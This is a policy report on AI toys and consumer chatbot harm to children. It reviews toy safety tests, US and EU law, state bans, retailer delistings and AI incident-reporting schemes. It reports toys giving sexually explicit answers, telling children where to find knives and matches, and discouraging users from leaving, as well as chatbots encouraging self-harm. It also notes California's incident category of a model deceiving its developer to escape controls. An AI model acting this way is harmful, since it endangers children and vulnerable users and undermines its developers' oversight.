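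Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes PIRG's 2026 tests of seven toys. Two of the toys, a panda and a bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and said where to find dangerous objects. Their filters weakened as the conversations went on. Giella's *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (2026) reports that Miko 3 had improved.

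| Toy | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma (FoloToy) | Said where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags; became sexually explicit in long conversations | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |
| Miko 3 (Miko) | Said where to find matches and plastic bags; sometimes discouraged the user from leaving | Less likely to protest when the user left; owners could turn the chatbot off |
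| Grok (Curio) | Refused most questions but said where to find plastic bags | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
| Smart AI Bunny (Alilo) | Gave sexually explicit answers | Did so again, and said where to find batteries, bleach, knives and plastic bags |
| AI Panda (GoLabs) | No result reported | Gave sexually explicit answers, a ten-point list of places to find knives, and instructions for lighting a match |
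| Kamomo (Ropet) | No result reported | Took photos in a mode that was supposed to prevent them |

Other testers found similar problems. In January 2026, Common Sense Media judged more than a quarter of AI toys' responses unsuitable for children (Carley, 2026, *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*). When NBC News tested a plush cat that its maker advertised for "safe roleplay" from the age of three, the toy described massacres and gang rape (Tangermann, 2026, *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*).

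### What a small test can and cannot show

A single bad conversation is enough to prove that a toy's safeguards can fail. A few researchers running hands-on tests can therefore find in weeks a hazard that injury data might take years to reveal.

Test conversations are much less useful for showing that a toy is safe than for showing that it is unsafe. Murray and colleagues point out that the toys answered the same question differently at different times, and they call their results a sample. If researchers held 50 separate conversations with a toy and none went wrong, its true failure rate could be as high as about 6 percent. Kumma's good result in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence than its bad result in 2025, and its maker could change the model at any time.

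The tests also do not show how often children hear such things. The researchers were adults trying to find the toys' limits, and the group concedes that a child is unlikely to ask about sexual practices as they did. A child is more likely to ask about matches. Common Sense Media's figure of a quarter likewise depends on what its testers chose to ask, so it does not mean that a quarter of what a child hears is unsuitable. Seven toys are also a small part of the market, since a coalition of child safety groups found more than 50 on Amazon's US site alone.

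The main limitation of toy tests is that they do not measure harm to children. They cannot show whether a five-year-old who learns from a toy where the matches are will get them, or how a year of friendship with a robot affects the way she makes friends. Researchers would have to follow children over time to find out, and Murray and colleagues say it is too early for such studies to exist.

### The CPSC's focus on physical injury

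Feldman (2026), the CPSC's acting chairman, set out the agency's position in *Keynote Remarks at Toy Fair*, a speech to the toy industry on February 16, 2026. He said that the agency's mission of protecting people from unreasonable risk of injury "has always meant physical injury". In his view, the CPSC has neither the expertise nor the authority to evaluate mental, emotional or psychological harm, and trying to do so might exceed the limits Congress set. He said that the agency's data showed no evidence so far that putting AI into toys had injured children. He wanted the industry to write standards through the ASTM committee responsible for the toy standard that federal law makes binding.

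The 1972 Act does not clearly support or rule out this reading. Its definition of a risk of injury includes serious illness and does not contain the word "physical". Severe depression is an illness in the ordinary sense, so a future commission could argue that the Act covers it. But the CPSC has applied the Act to physical hazards for half a century, and courts struck down its rules on magnets and window cords even though those hazards were plainly physical. Feldman has good reason to expect a rule on emotional dependence to do worse in court.

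Feldman also excluded physical harm unless a product's "physical characteristics or operation" proximately caused it. If a toy explains how to light a match and a child burns himself, the burn might fall within the CPSC's authority because talking is how the toy operates, but Feldman might equally call it a matter of content. Under the CPSC's regulations, a product can be defective because of its warnings or instructions. The agency would surely object to a leaflet in the box with instructions for a four-year-old on how to strike a match, and it is hard to see why it should treat the same words from a loudspeaker differently.

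The agency's staff had studied AI before chatbots became common in toys. Their 2021 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Consumer Products*, proposed a way to screen products for AI features and assess whether those features could contribute to a hazard. This screening could cover a toy robot whose software drives it into a child, and Feldman said nothing in his speech that rules out such a review.

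Feldman's statement about injuries is probably accurate but not very reassuring, because NEISS would probably not distinguish AI toys from ordinary ones, and few homes have had AI toys for long. He reminded manufacturers that they must report harm to the CPSC, but a company that accepts his view of the agency's authority may conclude that it need not report a frightening or sexual conversation.

Senators Amy Klobuchar, Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey had written to the CPSC in January, asking for an answer by the end of the month. According to the law blog Retail Consumer Products Law, they asked whether AI toys inhibit creativity, disrupt children's understanding of healthy relationships, and collect sensitive information even when they seem to be off. In Feldman's view, the CPSC has authority over almost none of this. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a children's online privacy law,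 and in September 2025 it ordered OpenAI and six other companies to report how their chatbots may affect children and teenagers. No federal agency has a clear duty to check how a talking toy affects children's development before the toy goes on sale.

Pressure from Congress continued after Feldman's speech. In a letter dated March 12, the Office of Senator Duckworth (2026) pointed out that OpenAI says ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, and asked why the company had agreed to work with the toy maker Mattel.

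### European law on software and mental health

The European Union has addressed both gaps in the American Act, though some of its rules are not yet in force. Its General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 13, 2024, requires those assessing a product to consider any ability it has to learn and evolve. The preamble adopts the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being. A preamble is not binding by itself, but this definition makes Feldman's narrow reading much harder to defend in Europe.

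The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation requires manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health when assessing a digital toy's safety. It entered into force on January 1, 2026, but applies only from August 1, 2030. Until then, a 2009 directive governs toys. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software as a product and lets people claim compensation for medically recognized damage to their psychological health. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026.

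European legislation therefore settles two questions that American courts and agencies are still arguing about. But it does not specify how manufacturers should measure a toy's effect on a child's mental health. Until a standards body develops a test, manufacturers will have a lot of freedom to decide whether their own toys are safe.

### California's four-year ban

California banned toys containing companion chatbots without waiting for a test. SB 867, which Governor Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, applies from January 1, 2027, to January 1, 2031. The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces, forbids making, selling or exchanging such a toy, possessing one with intent to sell it, or offering one to a retailer. Families may keep the toys they already own.

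The ban defines a toy as a physical product "designed, marketed, or manufactured for use in play by children under 16". The word "marketed" closes a loophole that sellers of lawn darts and magnet sets once used. The draft that a committee reviewed in June covered only products that the manufacturer designed or intended for children, so a company could have claimed that its toy was meant for adults. Many of the Amazon listings the coalition found promoted toys for children as young as three but gave an age setting of 16 to 18. Under the final wording, the promotion alone should bring such a toy within the ban.

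The law takes its definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243. The system must give adaptive, human-like responses and be capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by seeming human and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The definition excludes

- bots used only for customer service, business operations, research or technical help;
- video game characters that can discuss only the game and cannot talk about mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct; and
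- stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response.

A manufacturer might argue that a toy that forgets each conversation, as Miko 3 largely did in 2025, is legal because it cannot sustain a relationship. This argument would be weaker for Miko 3 because its maker advertised it as a child's "new best friend". But if companies removed memory to escape the ban, their toys might also become less likely to fail in long conversations.

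Enforcement depends on private lawsuits. A person injured by a violation can ask a court to stop it and claim the same damages as under SB 243. Legally, an injury can include lost money, so a parent who bought an illegal toy might be able to sue without showing that it hurt the child. Still, a law meant to prevent harm would work better if a public official could enforce it without waiting for a customer to sue.

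New York gave that job to its attorney general. On November 24, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys for children aged 12 and under. It takes effect on February 22, 2027, and each violation can cost up to $15,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years* (2026). Both bans begin after the 2026 holiday shopping season.

Feldman's view of the CPSC's authority may help the states, because an agency that says it cannot regulate psychological harm is unlikely to write a rule that displaces state rules on it.

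### Will a pause make the toys safer?

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian research group, objected that SB 867 treats a toy with content filters and parental controls the same as one with no safeguards. In *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026), the group argued that manufacturers lose any incentive to compete on safety if "no level of safety makes their product legal to sell". It also said that a ban only postpones the problem, because lawmakers will still have to decide in 2031 how to regulate the toys and will have learned little by then.

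The foundation also warned that the draft ban, which applied to products for anyone under 18, could cover tutoring tools and learning platforms. The final law lowers the age to 16 and covers only physical products. This excludes most learning software, but a talking robot that teaches spelling could still be illegal. Some children might therefore lose a useful way to learn. Murray and colleagues cite a study in which practice with a chatbot improved elementary school pupils' English.

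Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, replied in effect that no adequate standard exists for the toys to meet. The law "hits the pause button" so that the state can get protections right, he said in his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*. The nonprofit Children Now, the bill's sponsor, also said the law would give California time to write safety standards. The Assembly passed the bill 74 to 1, and the Senate passed it unanimously.

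The toy tests give each side some support. FoloToy suspended sales of Kumma in 2025 after PIRG published its findings, and the bear did much better in tests the next year, which suggests a company will fix a toy if it can sell it again. Alilo said in December 2025 that it was conducting a rigorous review, but its bunny failed again. Without a ban, parents would have to know which company had fixed its product. The Reason Foundation's point about incentives is weaker while only two states ban the toys, because manufacturers can still compete on safety everywhere else.

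Padilla's argument has a different problem, because SB 867 does not require anyone to write a standard. It contains only definitions, the ban and an end date. Unlike the phthalate ban of 2008, it creates no expert panel, and it orders no research and sets no deadline for a proposal. ASTM could add rules on conversation to the toy standard, but Feldman reads the Act as excluding psychological harm and has asked the industry for standards that fit that reading. The most useful outside work may come from Europe, where the new toy rules start to apply five months before California's ban ends.

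The industry's other objections concerned liability. *SB 867* (2026), a bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that the California Retailers Association asked lawmakers to make a store liable only if it knew that a toy broke the law. Lawmakers did not add this condition. A store may find it hard to tell what software a toy connects to, but a knowledge requirement would give stores a reason not to find out.

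### Retailers as regulators

Large retailers acted before either ban took effect. After NBC News contacted them about the plush cat, Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove it from their online stores. Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that by November 21, 2026, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had withdrawn the products PIRG had flagged. Two days later, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling AI toys for children until independent tests showed they were safe.

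Amazon first responded that it required sellers to follow the law. Tangermann (2026) reported in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* that by December 2 the company was removing most children's AI toys from its site. Amazon now says that brands need its approval before selling AI toys and must meet additional safety and privacy requirements. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that Amazon will not sell the toys in California once the ban begins. Walmart told Newsweek that it blocks children's AI toys that do not meet its certification requirements.

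This private regulation is, on paper, stricter than federal regulation. Within a few days, a retailer can require approval for a whole product category, without cost-benefit findings or a court hearing.

Retailers have restricted dangerous toys before, but after children had been injured. Water beads are small and swell in water, and they can block a child's intestine. Amazon, Walmart and Target restricted sales to children in 2023, when emergency departments were already seeing thousands of cases a year, according to Fortune (2023). The retailers restricted AI toys based only on test results, news coverage and a forthcoming state ban.

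But Amazon has not explained publicly what a toy must do to win approval, so outsiders cannot judge whether the test is good. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, an advocacy group that signed the letter, asked the company to make the process transparent and involve experts in child development. She also said that a few toys had "slipped through the cracks". In early December, eBay had not followed Amazon, and companions marketed to adults were still on Amazon's site. A company that adopts a policy within a week can also drop it that quickly. Delisting does not help families who already own a toy, although the coalition had asked the retailers to warn them and offer refunds.

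The companies that supply the models have similar power. OpenAI suspended the teddy bear's access to its service after PIRG's 2025 tests. A supplier can disable toys that are already in homes, which no retailer can do. OpenAI does not allow children under 13 to use its models directly, but it had let toy companies build products for younger children on them if the companies followed its rules on protecting minors. A toy company can also avoid a supplier's control by running a model that anyone can download.

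### How anticipatory are the bans?

California and New York banned AI toys without anyone having to show that one had injured a child, so the bans are clearly anticipatory as rules about toys. But the campaign for California's ban relied partly on deaths. In the committee's analysis, Padilla cited the death of Sewell Setzer, a Florida teenager who had used Character.AI, and warned that "this same technology is being put into toys".

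The ban also takes its definition of a companion chatbot and its means of enforcement from SB 243, which lawmakers passed after teenagers died. Without that law, the ban would have been harder to write and perhaps harder to pass. New York seems to have based its case more on the toys themselves, since the governor's office cited a consumer group's tests of toys for children aged 3 to 12.

Sewell's death is weak evidence about the risks of AI teddy bears. He was 14 and exchanged messages with a chatbot for months, partly about romance and suicide. A three-year-old is more likely to ask a bear for a story while a parent is in the next room. The risks to the younger child may be different, such as slower social development or trusting a toy's bad advice. They could also be worse in some ways. Children Now cited research suggesting that young children often believe talking machines have human-like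 knowledge and intentions. The toy tests are better evidence for the ban than the lawsuits because they involved the actual products.

The deaths may still explain why lawmakers acted. In 2015, Mattel sold Hello Barbie, a doll that sent a child's words over the internet and answered with one of thousands of scripted lines. It could bring up details from a conversation weeks later. Mattel withdrew it after a public backlash over hacking and privacy, but no state banned talking dolls. Hello Barbie was probably less dangerous than Kumma because it could only give scripted answers, and one doll is weak evidence. But the comparison suggests that worrying features alone may not be enough to produce a ban.

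As with cribs, how early California acted depends on how one defines the hazard. If the hazard is AI toys, the ban came before the first recorded injury. If it is any chatbot that forms a relationship with a child, the ban takes effect about 34 months after Sewell died, almost exactly the time between Reese Hamsmith's death and the button-battery rule.

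## Existing systems for reporting AI incidents

Two public collections gather AI incidents of every kind, mostly from the news. Several laws require companies to report certain incidents to a government, but the laws mainly cover cars, medical devices, high-risk uses of AI and possible catastrophes. A teenager's injury after weeks of talking to a chatbot could fall outside nearly all of these laws.

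### Collections built from the news

The AI Incident Database is a public website that has collected reports of harm from AI since about 2020. McGregor modeled it partly on the shared accident records of commercial aviation. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) credits those records with part of the industry's progress on safety. Deaths per passenger mile in commercial aviation have fallen 81-fold since 1970. The database covers alleged harms and near misses involving people, property or the environment, whether or not anyone has shown that the AI system was at fault.

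Anyone can submit a published report through a web form. An editor reviews it and decides whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database. Reports about the same event share a number, so 18 articles about the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes count as one incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) warns that matching reports by hand can be inconsistent and delays the discovery of new patterns. The paper tests software that compares the text of a new report with past incidents and gives the editor a ranked list of likely matches.

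*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database in March 2025. That is small compared with NEISS, whose hospitals record more than 962 product injuries on an average day.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar collection called the AI Incidents Monitor. It uses software to find news articles and group them by event, which lets it handle many more articles than a team of editors could. It also tracks hazards, events that could plausibly have led to harm. The European Commission wants its incident reporting to align with the OECD's work, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*.

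Both collections depend on what journalists choose to cover. Richards and colleagues point out that news outlets favor surprising or controversial events, that almost all of the database's reports are in English, and that people submit only a small fraction of the relevant articles. A handful of people, mostly current or former editors, have submitted hundreds of reports each. The database held 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes when Richards and colleagues studied it, but the US car safety agency expects about 3,700 crash reports a year involving driver assistance systems from all manufacturers.

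Unlike the NEISS hospitals, the incidents in these collections are not a probability sample, so they cannot produce a national estimate or a reliable trend. A rise in the count could mean more harm, more AI use or more interest from reporters.

The bias is probably severe for psychological harm. The deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine became widely known after their parents sued. If a child survives and the family tells nobody, the case will not appear in either collection. The database is more useful for showing that a kind of failure can happen. For example, it includes a chatbot on an eating disorder helpline that advised people to diet, which designers of health chatbots should know about.

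### How companies respond

News articles rarely explain what went wrong inside an AI system, so the database's editors hoped companies would explain it themselves. In 2023 the editors began tagging companies' official responses. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports on 48 incidents.

Richards and colleagues found that 97 percent of these reports did not fit the database's definition of a response. Most recorded the reactions of other people, such as victims and legislators, or a comment that a journalist or regulator had obtained from the company. Only five were official responses that a company had volunteered. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. Another came from the operator of a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping center. The companies promised to improve but did not explain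 what they had learned or what they would do differently.

The study also found that companies were not more accountable when it was clear who was responsible. The same organization had built and run the system in 45 percent of all incidents, but in only 33 percent of those with a tagged response. This is weak evidence about how companies behave, because nearly all the tagged responses came from other people or were indirect. The difference may only reflect that some incidents cause more public outcry. Fake nude images of students at a New Jersey high school drew 21 responses, one of the highest counts, although nobody knew who had made the software.

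Five is also probably an undercount, since editors may have missed some company statements. Even so, such a low number for 962 incidents suggests that companies will seldom explain their failures in public unless someone makes them.

### Crashes involving automated driving

The United States requires incident reports for one kind of AI that consumers buy. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety agency, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. It did not need a new law because it already had the power to demand information about possible defects.

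The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving, at least under some conditions. A driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current rules. A crash on a public road counts if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds beforehand until the crash ended. A company therefore cannot leave out a crash because the system handed control back to the driver at the last moment. The deadline depends on how serious the crash was:

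- The company has five days if someone died or went to the hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, a crash also counts if a vehicle had to be towed away.
- Less serious crashes involving automated driving systems are due by the 15th of the next month. These include crashes likely to have caused more than $1,000 in damage, and smaller ones in which the automated vehicle hit something.

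The reporting deadline runs from when the company receives "notice", which the order defines broadly. A news story, customer complaint or lawsuit counts, even if the company has not verified it. Section 15(b), by contrast, lets the company first judge whether its information points to a hazard. Under a rule like NHTSA's, Fisher-Price would have had to report the first Rock 'n Play death within days of hearing about it in December 2012. NHTSA's maximum penalty for a related series of violations is about $139 million, eight times the CPSC's.

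NHTSA publishes the reports every month with the companies' names, and it doesn't give companies the 15-day notice that the CPSC must give. A company can request confidentiality for only three items: the version of the system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. The narrative is a large exception because it describes how the crash happened.

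### What the crash reports can and cannot show

Complying with the order takes fairly little time. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) lists 106 companies and estimates that they will file about 3,700 reports a year on driver assistance and 5,400 on automated driving, plus a few hundred updates. Each takes about two hours to prepare. The total is 19,208 hours a year, an average of about 180 per company, though some companies will file far more reports than others.

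NHTSA staff use the reports to decide which crashes to investigate, and the agency says reports on driver assistance have informed numerous investigations. In October 2024, for example, it opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving software after four reported crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian.

Companies can also file misleading reports. In October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA compares companies' reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints, so it has some chance of catching an omission. It rejected suggestions to have each report verified first, because this would delay the warning.

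The main weakness of the data is that they lack a denominator for calculating crash rates. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies do not have to submit how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose one company reports 40 crashes over 20 million miles and another reports ten over one million. The second has five times the crash rate, but the first would look worse from the crash reports alone, which need not include the mileage.

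Companies also differ in how much they know about crashes involving their cars. Some cars transmit data to the manufacturer, which may learn of a crash almost immediately. Other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that the automated driving features were on. A company that monitors its cars closely can therefore appear more dangerous than one that does not. Chatbot companies would have the same problem, since those that look hardest for signs of self-harm would find the most.

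In 2026 several organizations and individuals asked NHTSA to change the order. The agency declined to require total mileage or reports of near misses, saying both would add to companies' work. It described the order as an "early-warning mechanism", not a way to compare companies, and said it can still ask for mileage during an investigation.

This position is reasonable for cars, because sensor data from a single crash can often show what the system did. It would be much less reasonable for chatbots, because a transcript can show that a chatbot gave a girl terrible advice, but not whether she would have hurt herself anyway. Comparing incidents with the base rate could show whether the chatbot raises the risk, but that requires usage figures.

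### The 2025 changes to the crash order

Early in President Trump's second term, some people expected NHTSA to repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The agency instead kept its basic structure and made it easier to comply with. From June 16, 2025, it

- dropped a one-day deadline, so that the fastest reports are now due in five days;
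- stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes, mainly those in which another vehicle hit the automated one and did little damage;
- let one company report a crash for all the companies involved, unless another has different information; and
- ended monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, and scheduled updates that contained nothing new.

NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 39 percent less time on reporting than it had estimated for the earlier version. Most of that reduction probably has little effect on safety, because it comes from no longer filing empty reports. Dropping minor crashes is a harder choice because a small collision can reveal a fault before it injures someone. But the agency had reviewed thousands of reports since 2021 and found that those on minor crashes were less likely to be useful. An advantage of starting with a broad reporting duty and narrowing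 it later is that the regulator can see what information it is giving up.

The order lasts until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems in many industries to report serious incidents. Under the definition quoted by DLA Piper (2025), these include any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or serious harm to a person's health.

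Article 73 requires the company to report to the authority in the country where the incident happened, as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, also sets final deadlines, counted from the day the company learns of the incident: ten days for a death, two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, and 15 days for most other serious incidents. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. Article 73 does not require anyone to publish the report.

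The company must also investigate, but it must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This rule is sensible for a product that a developer can update overnight, because a company could otherwise destroy the evidence of a fault by fixing it.

In draft guidance published in September 2025, the Commission expected these duties to begin in August 2026 (European Commission's *AI Act* (2025)). The EU has since postponed the rules on high-risk systems. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in certain products that other EU laws already regulate (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). The amendments (full text on EUR-Lex) do not postpone Article 73 by name, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that dates they do not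 address stay the same. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk begin only on the new dates, so companies will probably have nothing to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary chatbots. An AI toy might count as high-risk from August 2028, but only if the law on toys requires an outside body to assess it.

A separate duty covers some chatbots indirectly. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice sets more specific requirements. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign the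 code must report within two to 15 days, depending on severity, send updates every four weeks, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. They must also watch the news for incidents and give users a way to report them.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists serious harm to one person's health among the incidents that companies must report under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make companies more willing to file one. But the people who led the drafting say they assumed that the part of the code containing this duty would apply to only about five to 15 developers, according to the copy published by the Future of Life Institute as *Safety & Security Chapter*.

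### Catastrophes and medical devices

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly about catastrophes. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

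- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's internal parameters without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury; or
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

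A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to self-harm by 60 teenagers over a year, the cases would probably count as 60 separate incidents, none of which would reach the threshold. The reports are confidential, and the state will publish only an anonymized yearly summary.

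New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will publish annual reports.

Medical-device reporting has a much lower threshold. A manufacturer must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again, which captures some near misses. The deadline is five working days if the company has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer, within ten working days. The FDA puts many of these reports in a public database.

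These rules would work fairly well for harmful chatbots, but they apply only to medical devices. Whether software counts as one depends largely on whether its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A company that sells a chatbot as a general assistant or a friend can usually stay outside the rules, even if many people use it as a therapist.

### One case under every scheme

Suppose a 15-year-old girl goes to the hospital after harming herself. For weeks she had been telling a general-purpose chatbot about her distress, and some of its replies encouraged her. The chatbot's developer also makes one of the most advanced models. She recovers, and her parents send the conversations to the company, so it cannot claim ignorance. The table assumes she lives in the United States for the American schemes and in the EU for the European ones.

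| Scheme | Would anyone have to report the case? | To whom | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | No, though anyone could submit a published report | The editors | No deadline |
| OECD monitor | No, and it would appear only if the news covered it | Nobody | No deadline |
| NHTSA's crash order | No, because it covers only vehicles | Nobody | Not applicable |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No, because an ordinary chatbot is not high-risk | Nobody | Not applicable |
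| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Possibly the developer, if it suspects that its model contributed | The AI Office | Within 15 days under the code |
| California's SB 53 | No, because the harm is not of a listed kind | Nobody | Not applicable |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, for much the same reason | Nobody | Not applicable |
| US medical-device rules | No, unless the chatbot is a medical device | Nobody | Not applicable |
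| Section 15(b) | Probably not, because the CPSC may have no authority over chatbots | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Adam's Law, from July 2027 | No, because her parents already know | Nobody | Not applicable |

In the United States, probably nobody would have to report what happened to the girl to a government agency. If a robotaxi had instead knocked her off her bicycle, even without hurting her, its operator would have had to report the crash to NHTSA within five days, and NHTSA would have published the report with the company's name.

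Europe comes closest to covering the case, but the duty to report depends on whether the developer suspects a causal link. A company that believes the girl would have harmed herself anyway might decide it has nothing to report. NHTSA's order avoids this problem because the duty depends only on whether the system was on and what happened. A similar rule for chatbots could depend on whether the person had recently used the chatbot, but it would cover many cases with no causal link because so many teenagers use chatbots.

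If the girl had died, the deadline under the EU code would be shorter, but the American rows would stay much the same. If she had used a companion app that a small company built on a free model, the app's maker would have no duty under Article 55, which applies to the model's developer. That developer might never learn of her case, because the conversations would be on someone else's servers.

The case also assumes that her parents found the conversations and contacted the company. If they had not, the company might not know about the injury, and the hospital might not know about the conversations. Only the medical-device rules require hospitals to report injuries to manufacturers, and they would not apply to this chatbot.

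## What a surveillance system for consumer AI harm would need

In the United States, the girl's injury could go uncounted because no agency has the job of collecting such cases. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that most jurisdictions lacked legal mandates, shared categories and systematic procedures for reporting AI incidents. A working system would need a case definition, several sources of reports, denominators for calculating rates of harm, investigators, thresholds for action, and an organization with the responsibility and money to run it.

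### Deciding what counts as a case

A case definition specifies which events people should include when they file and sort reports. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found that existing definitions treat near misses differently, and asked whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. For consumer AI, it would make sense to count each harmed person as a case, then group the cases by product, model version and type of failure. If one fault contributed to self-harm by 60 teenagers, the system would show 60 cases of one problem.

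The definition should grade severity separately from the likelihood that the product caused the harm. Severity could have four levels:

1. a near miss, such as a chatbot describing a method of self-harm to a user who does not act on it;
2. harm that disrupts someone's sleep, schoolwork or relationships for weeks;
3. harm that needs hospital treatment; and
4. death.

Investigators could grade causation as drug safety staff do, using terms such as "probable", "possible" and "unlikely". They would consider the timing, the chatbot's replies, other likely causes, and whether the problem eased when the person stopped using the product. They would record Adam Raine's death at the highest level of severity and grade causation "possible" until an independent reviewer had read all the conversations. The case would be included in the count even if his parents and OpenAI still disputed the cause.

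Separate grades would also fix a weakness in the European rules, under which a company reports only if it suspects a causal link. The company would instead report what happened and what the chatbot said, and somebody else would judge the cause.

### Where the reports would come from

Each source would miss cases that another could catch.

| Source | What it could add | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
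| Chatbot companies' records | The conversation, the model version and the hours of use | What happened to the user afterward |
| Emergency departments | Injuries and their treatment | Chatbot use, unless staff ask about it |
| Medical examiners | Deaths, and sometimes the contents of a phone | Conversations on a locked or missing phone |
| Crisis lines | Distress before an injury | People who never call |
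| The public | Failures nobody had thought to look for | Cases in which nobody suspects the chatbot |
| Independent tests | Failures before anyone is hurt | How often real users meet them |

The companies' records matter most when a person has told nobody else, because hospitals and crisis lines can't report what they were never told. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend.

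But companies will not notice everything in their own records. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Psychological harm may well be harder for software to detect than faults in cloud services. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of human reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.

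Hospitals could help with little extra work by asking patients who have harmed themselves whether they had talked to a chatbot about it. If NEISS-R does replace hand coding with electronic records, software could search those records for the answer. Crisis line staff could ask callers the same question.

News coverage is a poor substitute for these sources. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with self-driving cars in California, where companies must report every collision during testing to the state within ten days. It compared monthly collisions with incidents in the news-based AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was only 0.12, where 0 means the two are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly. Allowing for late news reports raised it to 0.2. The database never listed more than four incidents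 in a month, while the state received reports of up to 22 collisions. News coverage probably tracks harm in private conversations even less well, because crashes happen in public and attract reporters.

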